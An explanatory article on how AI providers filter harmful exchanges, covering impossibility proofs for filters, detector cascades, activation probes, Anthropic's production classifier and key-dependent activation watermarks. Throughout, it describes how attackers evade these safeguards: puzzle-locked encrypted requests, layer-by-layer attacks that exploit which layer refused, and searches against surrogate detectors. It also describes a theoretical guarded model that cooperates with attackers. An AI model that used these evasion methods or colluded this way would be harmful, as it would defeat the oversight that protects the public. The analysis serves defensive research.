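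Reading the prompt and answer together therefore helps with harm that neither reveals alone, but it doesn't remove the weakness of a fixed boundary.

### Filters that can't be perfect

Some researchers have asked whether any filter could catch all harmful exchanges without blocking harmless ones. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proved two limits on filters that judge text by its meaning.

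No filter can block every malicious program and allow every harmless one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A perfect filter would be such an algorithm. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is usually right, or one that blocks some harmless programs to be safe.

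The other limit applies to answers of limited length, which are the only kind a real model produces, and to a filter that sees only the answer. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes.
- A harmful answer is still harmful in code if the user can decode it.
- The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

For any harmless text A and harmful text B, there is a code that swaps A and B and leaves every other text unchanged. A user who knew this code could receive A and recover B, so the filter would have to treat A as harmful. Since A could be any harmless text, the filter has to block everything if even one text is harmful.

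The proof includes codes that would be useless to an attacker, such as one that swaps A and B. The user must already have B to describe that code, so they learn nothing from the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would usually need a code they could use without already knowing the answer. Encryption is one example, but encrypted text normally looks nothing like an ordinary answer, so a filter can flag it without decoding it.

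Glukhov and colleagues also note that this second result doesn't cover a filter that reads the input and output together. An exchange classifier receives the user's description of the code, but a classifier weaker than the guarded model may not be able to follow that description.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit that depends on this difference in ability. They considered a filter that reads prompts and runs much faster than the guarded model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working together. A standard version asks for

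r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Whoever creates the puzzle chooses n as the product of two prime numbers and can use them as a shortcut.

For example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can first calculate 2¹⁰ mod (6 × 10), which is 4, and then the solution, 2⁴ mod 77, which is 16. Without the primes, they would have to start from 2 and square ten times in succession, reducing modulo 77. The number 77 is easy to factor, but there is no known practical way to factor a product of two very large primes on ordinary computers.

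Ball and colleagues prove that there is a guarded model for which an attacker can generate harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof assumes that harmless users send a wide variety of prompts and that some puzzles take a minimum amount of time to solve. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using a puzzle's solution as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter does not.

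A filter as powerful as the model could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, because a developer who could build and trust one could use it instead of the model. That argument is weaker for a commercial provider, which might reasonably run a second copy of its best model on a few suspicious exchanges. But providers normally use weaker detectors to save money. Cunningham and colleagues used a fine-tuned Haiku 3.5 to protect Opus 4, a much more capable model. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so real models also differ in decoding ability.

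In practice, a weaker detector can flag text because it looks encoded, even if it can't decode it. This may be why most of the ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested failed to get past the exchange classifier. The theorem rules out this response by constructing harmful prompts that look just like ordinary ones, but it requires a model that searches prompts for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum programs that seemed artificial until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

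They also prove that filters can fail even when they have more computing power than the model, but these results need stronger assumptions about the model. In one version, the model shares a secret key with the attacker. In another, it has a public key that anyone can use to send it hidden requests. Both versions assume that the guarded model cooperates with the attacker, which goes well beyond ordinary misuse.

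Another of their theorems covers filters that read the prompt and answer together, as an exchange classifier does. They show that every model has a malicious version whose answers are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, they hide the harmful content in a puzzle that no efficient program can solve, and define harm using an "oracle", a stand-in for the real world that can solve the puzzle and determine the consequences.

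This theorem has little bearing on requests for weapon instructions, because the person asking would gain nothing from an answer locked in a puzzle they couldn't solve. It is more relevant to answers whose harmful effects nobody can foresee. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

They conclude that filters without access to the model's internals cannot guarantee safety. Glukhov and colleagues' results likewise do not cover methods that use internal representations, such as the activation probe Anthropic added to its later system. If the guarded model has to decode a request to answer it, its activations may contain the decoded meaning, although the probe still has to recognise it.

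None of these theorems shows how many queries an attacker needs in practice, how much a disguise damages the answer, or how many harmless exchanges a provider would have to block to catch the harmful ones.

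## Several detectors in sequence

Anthropic's exchange classifier took more compute to run than the two detectors it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by putting a lighter detector in front of it. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the first detector screens every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to the second. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because harmless users normally don't notice when their exchanges are escalated.

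Providers also combine detectors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. A cascade doesn't automatically provide this protection, because the second, more compute-intensive detector only checks exchanges that the first one escalates.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, and either can block an exchange by itself. If their errors are independent, the second detector misses 10% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1%. If they have the same blind spots, they miss the same 10%, and the second detector adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

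share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two detectors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same exchanges.

If the system blocks an exchange only when both detectors flag it, as in the simplest cascade, a harmful exchange gets through whenever either detector misses it.

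| Correlation between misses | Missed if either detector can block | Missed if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

False positives follow the opposite pattern. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, independently of each other, a system that blocks when either flags an exchange will stop about 2% of them, while a system that blocks only when both do will stop 0.01%. The developer of a cascade therefore sets the first detector's threshold low, so that it misses few harmful exchanges, even though it escalates many harmless ones. If the first detector misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second independently misses 10%, the cascade misses 10.9%, slightly more than the second would miss alone.

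### Seven safeguards around one model

The formula applies to a fixed set of exchanges, but an attacker looks for exchanges that get past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on Vicuna 7B, an open model that refuses relatively little. They gave it seven safeguards: a guard model, two activation probes, two filters for unusual text, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote. They ran adaptive attacks against each safeguard separately and against all seven together, using 100 harmful requests.

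With no safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the majority vote reduced it to 65%, while the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. All seven together reduced it to 2%, which is too close to the guard model's 3% to count as an improvement. But they refused 83% of the harmless prompts in the same benchmark, compared with 26% for the guard model alone and 8% for the unprotected model. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the seven safeguards refused 398.

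Testing the safeguards separately underestimated both how often attacks would succeed against the combined system and how often it would refuse harmless prompts. Without the guard model, separate attacks beat all six remaining safeguards on 47% of requests, but an attack on the six together succeeded on 57%. In separate tests, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards, but the assembled system refused 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so they can cause refusals in combination that none of them causes alone.

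In this experiment, the overlap between safeguards' misses gave little information about which ones a provider should combine to complement each other. The misses of two safeguards had an average correlation of 0.59, excluding pairs with the guard model. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

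The guard model's good result also depended on the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second attack, in which a language model reworded the requests, the success rate against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, with only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Both results come from small open models, and a large provider's detectors may behave differently. Still, to measure how well a layered system works, an evaluator has to test the assembled system against more than one kind of attack.

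### Combining a probe's scores for each token

An activation probe makes a good first layer because it takes almost no compute to run on every exchange. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), probes detect malicious inputs better if the developer adds a short classification question after the user's text and reads the activations at the end of that question.

A basic probe scores each token, and the developer has to decide how to combine the scores into a verdict on the whole text. Averaging works badly on long prompts. If 100 tokens score +5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful passage.

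Kramár and colleagues tried several other methods on prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Some of these prompts were buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. An attention probe computes a weighted average across tokens and learns during training which tokens to weight more heavily. The probe they selected for further testing instead computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model used as a zero-shot judge.

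| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 1.1% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0.3% |
| Highest ten-token average | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.3% |

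The developers trained all three probes without very long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to about 1%, but took 22 times the resources. Changing how the probe combined its scores lowered the miss rate nearly as much without the extra resources.

Using the highest score creates a different problem, because a longer text gives the probe more chances to flag something harmless. One version that took the highest single-token scores missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The selected probe reduces this problem by averaging scores over ten tokens at a time, so one odd token can't determine the result. It flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

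Even the best probes missed many of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Their work helped Google put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini, so this limitation affects a method already in use.

### Choosing what to escalate

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as misuse if it is above the upper one. Flash decides the cases in between. At some settings, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector could achieve alone, though the error bars were wide and overlapped.

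The combination can beat Flash alone because the probe is better on some inputs. For example, the probe missed 2% of a set of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 9%. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse.

A cascade of detectors does not always outperform the best detector in it. *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, tested a cascade on 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests.

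| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen alone | 264 of 300 | 13 of 210 |
| Generative judge alone | 289 of 300 | 30 of 210 |
| Cascade | 279 of 300 | 32 of 210 |

The cascade cost less to run than the judge alone because it used the judge on only a quarter of the requests, but it caught fewer attacks and raised slightly more false alarms. A weak second detector can also discard correct alarms. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied hidden malicious actions by AI agents, found that adding a small language model as the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 16% to 0.7% but lost two true alarms.

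*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes a different kind of first stage in OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier checks whether the text is about biology, and if it is, a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harmful intent, and an attacker would have to hide the subject to avoid escalation. But every ordinary biology question also goes to the reasoning model. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their first stage to look for harmful exchanges directly, which should send fewer harmless ones to the second stage.

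### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two fine-tuned language models. The first was about a third the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second model. If running the second model on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Reducing the second stage's compute could therefore save little. The developers then replaced the first stage with a linear probe.

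At each token t, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)), where zₜ = W · ψₜ + b.

ψₜ is a list of the guarded model's activations at that token, joined together from all its layers. W · ψₜ is their sum, weighted by the learned weights W, and b is a learned constant. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate detector with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

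Because the system stops an answer as soon as its score crosses the threshold, one stray token could interrupt a harmless answer. The developers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

In deployment, they use an exponential moving average instead:

sₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁,

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly older scores fade. The system needs to store only the previous average, not the last 16 scores. Some smoothing helped, but too much made the probe worse.

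The training labels created another difficulty because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If two exchanges started with the same harmless paragraph and only one later became harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph. An operator who has to decide token by token needs the score to stay low until harmful material appears.

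Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest:

loss = Σ wₜLₜ, where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ e^(z̄ₖ/τ).

Lₜ is the usual −ln(p) penalty at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens k that the loss covers. τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the developers set it to 1.

For example, an exchange with four positions might have smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3. The probe classifies the first three positions as harmless and the last as harmful. The table shows the total penalty under each possible label.

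| Correct label | Equal weights | Weights that favour high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Equal weights heavily penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. The weighted loss almost removes this penalty. If the whole exchange is harmless, the weighted loss heavily penalises a single high score, which is appropriate because that score could have stopped the whole answer. The weights always add up to 1, so the probe is still penalised if it gives a harmful exchange low scores throughout.

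The developers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work they hadn't used for training. Smoothing and weighting each improved the results, and using both worked best. When the probe used activations from every layer, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. That rate was almost as low as with a detector fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and lower than with the smaller language model the probe was meant to replace. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

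Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The stored exchanges can't test this, since nobody designed them to evade the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are evidence against the claim. One of their probes had an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. However, their attacker could check each candidate prompt against the probe, which Anthropic's customers can't do directly. An attacker with a surrogate probe would be somewhere between these two positions. Their probe also read only one layer of a small model.

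### Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 runs the probe on every exchange while the guarded model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a detector fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These are the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. A strong enough score from one detector can therefore outweigh an opposing score from the other.

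Combining the probe with the Haiku detector worked better than combining two fine-tuned language models. On the stored red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku detector's than the smaller language model's were, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the same data they used to measure success, which usually inflates the result. But equal weights did almost as well, so the inflation was probably small.

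The combined score applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold avoids the Haiku detector. This is harder than evading a probe that blocks exchanges on its own, because the threshold for escalation is much lower than the threshold for blocking. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, roughly 110 times the 0.05% that the system flagged.

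During that month, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The 0.05% includes all flagged exchanges, harmful or not, although Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates probably differ little if misuse is rare.

| | Exchange classifier alone | Cascade of two language models | Production system |
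|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, with the original separate detectors as 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Traffic escalated | none | about 10% | 5.5% |
| Traffic flagged | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-teaming attempts | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bounty attacks that answered all eight questions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

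The clearest result is the reduction in cost, which falls from 0.43 to 0.055 in the same unit as before. This is the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The probe uses almost no compute, so the cost depends mainly on how many exchanges reach the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The production system flagged at least as much traffic as the two systems before it, though the measurements come from different models and periods.

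Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No participant found a strategy that answered all eight questions in enough detail to count. The vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four systems, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. A result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time if the production system were no harder to break than the original separate detectors, and about half the time if it were no harder to break than the earlier cascade. Participants made about 114 attempts an hour, so many of the attempts were probably not independent.

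The red-teaming program may also have missed universal jailbreaks. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade of two language models, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty program had recorded none for that system after 569,000 attempts, nearly three times the number it later recorded against the production system. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the later program is therefore weak evidence that similar experts could not find one. Zhu and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier support this, since an automated attack did far better than most jailbreaks made by people.

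### Beating the layers one at a time

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers could exploit the layered structure itself. The researchers, most of them at the safety organisation FAR.AI, protected Qwen3-14B with one detector for inputs and another for outputs. Either detector could block an exchange, so this was a layered system rather than an escalation cascade.

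They first compared different detectors in these positions. The best was a few-shot judge built on Gemma 2, a general open model with 9 billion parameters. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google fine-tuned from the same base model. This held against three ready-made attacks and on two sets of harmful requests. On ClearHarm, a set of requests chosen because any useful answer would be clearly harmful, none of the three attacks got past the few-shot judges.

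McKenzie and colleagues then built an attack that targets the layers one at a time, and it succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. They assumed that users could tell whether the input detector, the guarded model or the output detector had stopped a request.

Knowing which layer stopped each attempt greatly reduces the attacker's work. Suppose that each of two layers independently lets through one attempt in 1,000. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt got past both, success takes 1,000,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt, and can keep what worked against the first while working on the second, success takes about 2,000, because the attempts needed for each layer add instead of multiplying. Real layers won't fit this model exactly, but revealing which one stopped an attempt can remove most of the protection that independent errors would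 otherwise provide.

The 71% figure is based on a different definition of attack success from the one used elsewhere here. McKenzie and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 40 attempts produced a harmful answer and passed both detectors. If attempts were independent and every request equally difficult, a success rate of about 3% per attempt would be enough to reach 71%. The figure was also the highest among four versions of the attack. On the other hand, the researchers counted only answers with the highest possible harmfulness score, and they set the detectors' thresholds to refuse 15% of harmless prompts. Few providers could tolerate so many false positives, so a practical version of the system would probably be easier to beat.

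With no detectors in place, the layer-by-layer attack worked less well against Qwen than the simpler attack it was based on, because the material added to get past the detectors sometimes led the model's response away from the request.

In another test, the researchers developed the attack against their own pipeline, which used a different general model as a zero-shot judge, and then tried it on the Gemma pipeline. It succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests. They describe this as an attack with no access to the target, but to save time they chose the most promising versions by testing them on the target's individual detectors. An attacker who really had no access would have to choose versions some other way, and might do worse.

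Neither result applies directly to a system like Anthropic's. The output detectors in these tests read complete answers, whereas Anthropic's system checks an answer while the guarded model is still writing it. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would not work against a detector of that kind. But they also report finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately. At the time, Claude Opus 4's API showed which component had blocked a request, and the researchers could infer this for GPT-5.

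### The cost of hiding which layer responded

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making every refusal look the same, whether it comes from a detector or from the guarded model. A provider could do this by having the guarded model write the refusal when a detector flags an exchange. This takes little extra computation if the system flags only 0.05% of traffic. The larger drawback is that harmless users lose notices like the one in Anthropic's apps and can no longer tell a detector's mistake from the model's own judgment.

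Streaming also limits what a provider can hide. If an answer stops halfway through, the user knows the prompt passed the first check. The provider could hold back the whole answer until the checks finish, but then every user would have to wait.

Response times can reveal the same information, since a system responds faster when it blocks a prompt immediately than when it generates an answer first. The researchers therefore suggest running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the request. This adds work only for flagged requests in a layered system where each detector already reads everything, but it may require much more computation in an escalation cascade. If escalation noticeably delays an answer, a user could learn that the first stage flagged the request even when the answer gets through. Running the second stage on all traffic would remove the difference, but at Anthropic's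 escalation rate of 5.5%, that stage would use about 18 times as much computation, which would cancel most of the saving. A fixed delay would use less computation but slow down every answer.

These measures don't stop an attacker who develops the attack on another pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the detectors and closely related models private, including by not offering them as a separate public moderation service. They also suggest fine-tuning on private data or starting from an unreleased model. A provider that follows this advice can't use the cheapest option, which is an unmodified open guard model. It also makes it harder for outside researchers to find the detector's weaknesses before an attacker does.

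## Detectors that depend on a secret key

Even if a provider keeps its detector private, an attacker can train an imitation and test attacks on it. The provider can make these tests less reliable by having the detector's decisions depend on a random secret, called a key. The attacker can still build a copy with a different key, but an attack that passes the copy may fail against the provider's detector.

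### What a key can achieve

For a harmful exchange x, let p(x) be the share of possible keys with which the detector would miss x. A detector without a key either misses x or catches it, so p(x) is 1 or 0, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can search until they find an exchange that it misses. If the detector has a key the attacker doesn't know, x gets through with probability p(x), and the attacker's best option is the exchange with the highest p(x) they can find.

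Suppose a detector misses 30% of harmful exchanges, and the key alone determines which ones. Then p(x) is 0.3 for every exchange, and private testing doesn't improve the attacker's chances. But if the detector misses the same 30% whatever the key, p(x) is 1 for those exchanges and the key gives no protection. Even in the first case, the key only stops attackers from improving on the detector's ordinary miss rate and doesn't lower that rate.

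A provider can keep one key or draw a new one for each exchange. If p(x) is 0.2 and flags have no consequences, someone who sends the same request ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one past freshly drawn keys. With a fixed key, the chance stays at about 20%, because the key gives the same result each time. But an attack that gets past a fixed key keeps working until the provider changes the key.

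### How activation watermarking works

A watermark is usually a hidden signal in a text or image that someone with the right key can detect. Activation watermarking, a method from Aremu and colleagues, puts the signal in the guarded model's activations instead.

An ordinary activation probe uses a direction in the activations that already separates harmful from harmless text. An attacker with the same model can find much the same direction. Activation watermarking starts from a random direction unrelated to harm, then trains the guarded model to use it.

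The provider uses the key to generate a list w of random numbers, one for each number in the activations at a chosen layer. It measures how closely the activations hₜ at token t line up with w by their cosine similarity:

cₜ = (hₜ · w) / (|hₜ| |w|).

The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. (If the provider uses several layers, it adds up their similarities.) Two random lists of 4,000 numbers nearly always have a similarity between about −0.05 and 0.05, so an attacker can learn almost nothing about the provider's key from their own.

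The provider then fine-tunes the guarded model on exchanges that carry a harmful or harmless label. The training minimises

loss = Σ (KLₜ − λrₜcₜ) for a harmful answer, and

loss = Σ (KLₜ + λrₜcₜ) for a harmless one.

KLₜ measures how far the model's predictions for the next word have moved from those of an untouched copy, so this term penalizes changes to what the model writes. The other term rewards activations that point along w in harmful answers and against w in harmless ones. λ sets the strength of the watermark.

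In a harmful answer, a separate guard model identifies where the harmful material starts, and the sum starts there. The weight rₜ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the tokens in the sum, because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on.

When the system is running, it can't know in advance where harmful material begins, so it scores the whole answer:

T = Σ vₜcₜ / Σ vₜ, where vₜ = position of token t in the answer / length of the answer.

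For example, if an answer has four tokens with similarities of −0.2, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and T is 0.15. The simple average is 0.05. The detector flags the answer if T is above a threshold set on harmless data. As with an ordinary probe, the calculation adds very little compute.

### Attacks prepared with another key

Aremu and colleagues compared their watermark detector with two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and an activation probe, using each to guard Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each detector, they ran an automated search for prompts that produced harmful answers and passed a surrogate detector, then tried those prompts on the target detector. At a 1% false-positive rate, the evasion rates were 85% for Llama Guard 3, 79% for Qwen3Guard, 93% for the probe and 37% for the watermark.

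The probe is the most informative comparison because the researchers trained it on the same data and layers as the watermark. Its poor result conflicts with the earlier paper *Activation Monitoring*, which found detectors of this kind more robust than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. But it fits Zhang and colleagues' results on HiddenDetect, the design this probe follows. Their adaptive attack got a harmful answer past HiddenDetect in 90% of attempts on Vicuna 7B.

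The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the key, because the watermark, unlike the probe, also changes the guarded model. A cleaner test would be to attack the watermark with and without the right key. Aremu and colleagues did something close to this by preparing prompts against each of several keys and trying them on all the others. Evasion was highest when the keys matched, but some prompts still evaded the detector when they didn't, and the researchers concluded that some of the detector's mistakes don't depend on the key.

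An attacker can look for those mistakes by testing prompts against several detectors with different keys. In a test with four keys, 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts passed all four detectors, and 6 of those 16 also passed a fifth detector with a new key. If every candidate had a 36% chance of passing each detector, independently of the others, about 17 would pass the first four and about 6 of those would also pass the fifth. The result is therefore what a provider would hope for, since it gives no sign that passing four detectors makes a prompt more likely to pass a fifth.

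With only 16 prompts, though, the true transfer rate could be from about 15% to 65%. An attacker could also use more than four keys, since fine-tuning one watermarked model of this size took about four hours on a single graphics card.

### The attacker's better option

An attacker does not have to adapt to the detector. When the researchers ran the same kind of search without consulting any detector, the resulting prompts evaded the watermark 68% of the time, almost twice as often as the adaptive prompts. An attacker who knows the method can discover this privately by testing both approaches on surrogates with different keys, and would then choose the non-adaptive one.

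The table gives evasion rates at a 1% false-positive rate for all the attacks. The last three kinds of attack are also non-adaptive and use ready-made ways of disguising a request.

| Detector | Search, adaptive | Search, non-adaptive | Fictional framing | Translation | Disguised text | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% | 90% | 85% | 66% | 64% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79% | 88% | 77% | 39% | 61% | 88% |
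| Activation probe | 93% | 75% | 86% | 62% | 33% | 93% |
| Watermark | 37% | 68% | 67% | 34% | 46% | 68% |

If the attacker uses the best available attack on each detector, the rate is 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the other detectors. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than 37% against 79% to 93%. The published fractions are consistent with a total of 168 harmful answers, so the watermark's true rate could be between about 60% and 75%.

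The 37% evasion rate is also hard to explain by the wrong key alone. If the key had only made the surrogate's feedback useless, the adaptive prompts should have evaded the watermark about as often as prompts chosen without feedback, which did so 68% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of prompts, and the adaptive set may have been easier to catch. Both guard models also caught more of the adaptive prompts, by 5 and 9 percentage points, but the watermark's gap is 31 points, so the difference between the prompt sets probably doesn't explain it alone.

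In one respect, the table understates how well the watermark compares with the guard models. The attacks on the guard models used a different guard model as a stand-in. With exact copies of the target models, which anyone can download, the evasion rates would be close to 100%.

The remaining advantage matters more against an attacker who needs several answers. If the provider ends access at the first flag and the detector's misses are independent, an attacker who needs five harmful answers would get all five 15% of the time with the watermark, and 53% to 70% of the time with the other detectors at the worst-case rates in the table. But with a fixed key the misses may not be independent, because a style of prompt that evades the detector once may do so again.

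For attacks that use fictional framing, an earlier version of the paper reports a true-positive rate of 21% at the same threshold, which would mean an evasion rate of 79% instead of 67%. If the earlier figure is right, the watermark's worst case is closer to the guard models' than the table suggests.

The earlier version also reports very low success for attacks developed on Mistral 7B and then used on the watermarked Qwen model. The automated search succeeded only 0.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.93. These two numbers can't describe the same harmful answers, because a detector that caught 99.5% of them at a 1% false-positive rate would have an AUROC of at least 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985. The 0.5% probably counts every attempt, including those that never produced a harmful answer. In that case, it mostly reflects how poorly the jailbreaks worked on a different model.

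### Mistakes that don't depend on the key

The key hides the direction of the signal, but an attacker who knows the method knows everything else about the detector, including how it combines the tokens' scores. If the four similarities in the earlier example come in the opposite order, with the harmful material first, T falls from 0.15 to −0.05. Aremu and colleagues report that the detector sometimes misses harmful content that makes up a small part of an otherwise harmless answer, or that appears indirectly in a story. Changing the key would not obviously fix either problem.

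Longer answers could make this worse. The researchers usually limited answers to 256 tokens, but detailed instructions can be many times longer.

The watermark is also limited by the labels used to train it. If the people or models that labelled the training data didn't recognise some kind of harm, the guarded model learns, for every key, to line up its activations against w when it produces that harm. The evaluation has the same problem, because it relied on a GPT model to decide which answers were harmful.

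The key brings no clear benefit on ordinary harmful text. The earlier version of the paper tests the watermark without jailbreaks on BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the training examples. The watermark's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for Qwen3Guard. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the reported miss figure was 0.33 for the watermark and 0.20 for Qwen3Guard. A provider that expects mostly careless users might reasonably prefer Qwen3Guard, or run both.

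### The cost of changing the guarded model

Unlike adding a guard model, adding a watermark changes the model itself. In the current version of the paper, the watermarked model's scores fell by at most about two percentage points on seven standard benchmarks, including a drop from 77% to 75% on a test of following instructions. The earlier version reported a loss of 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Aremu and colleagues found that faster training rates pulled the model further from its original behaviour and lowered its scores, so the loss depends a good deal on how carefully the provider trains the watermark.

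Detection also worked about as well on a larger Qwen model, a Llama model and a Mistral model as on the original. These tests were non-adaptive, so they show that the watermark can be added to other models but not that the key protects it there.

Changing the key is also harder than changing a password. The key is only a seed for a random-number generator, but to replace it the provider has to fine-tune the model again, set a new threshold, and check that the model still works. Four hours is manageable for a model with 7 billion parameters, but frequent changes could be impractical for a frontier model, which may need weeks of testing before release. A provider could prepare several watermarked versions in advance and switch between them, but it would have to test and maintain them all.

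### Using several keys to identify the violation

Random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a provider can train one model with many watermarks and give each policy its own. Aremu and colleagues tested this by teaching a model secrets about 20 fictional people, with a separate watermark for each person. When the model revealed a secret, the strongest watermark identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

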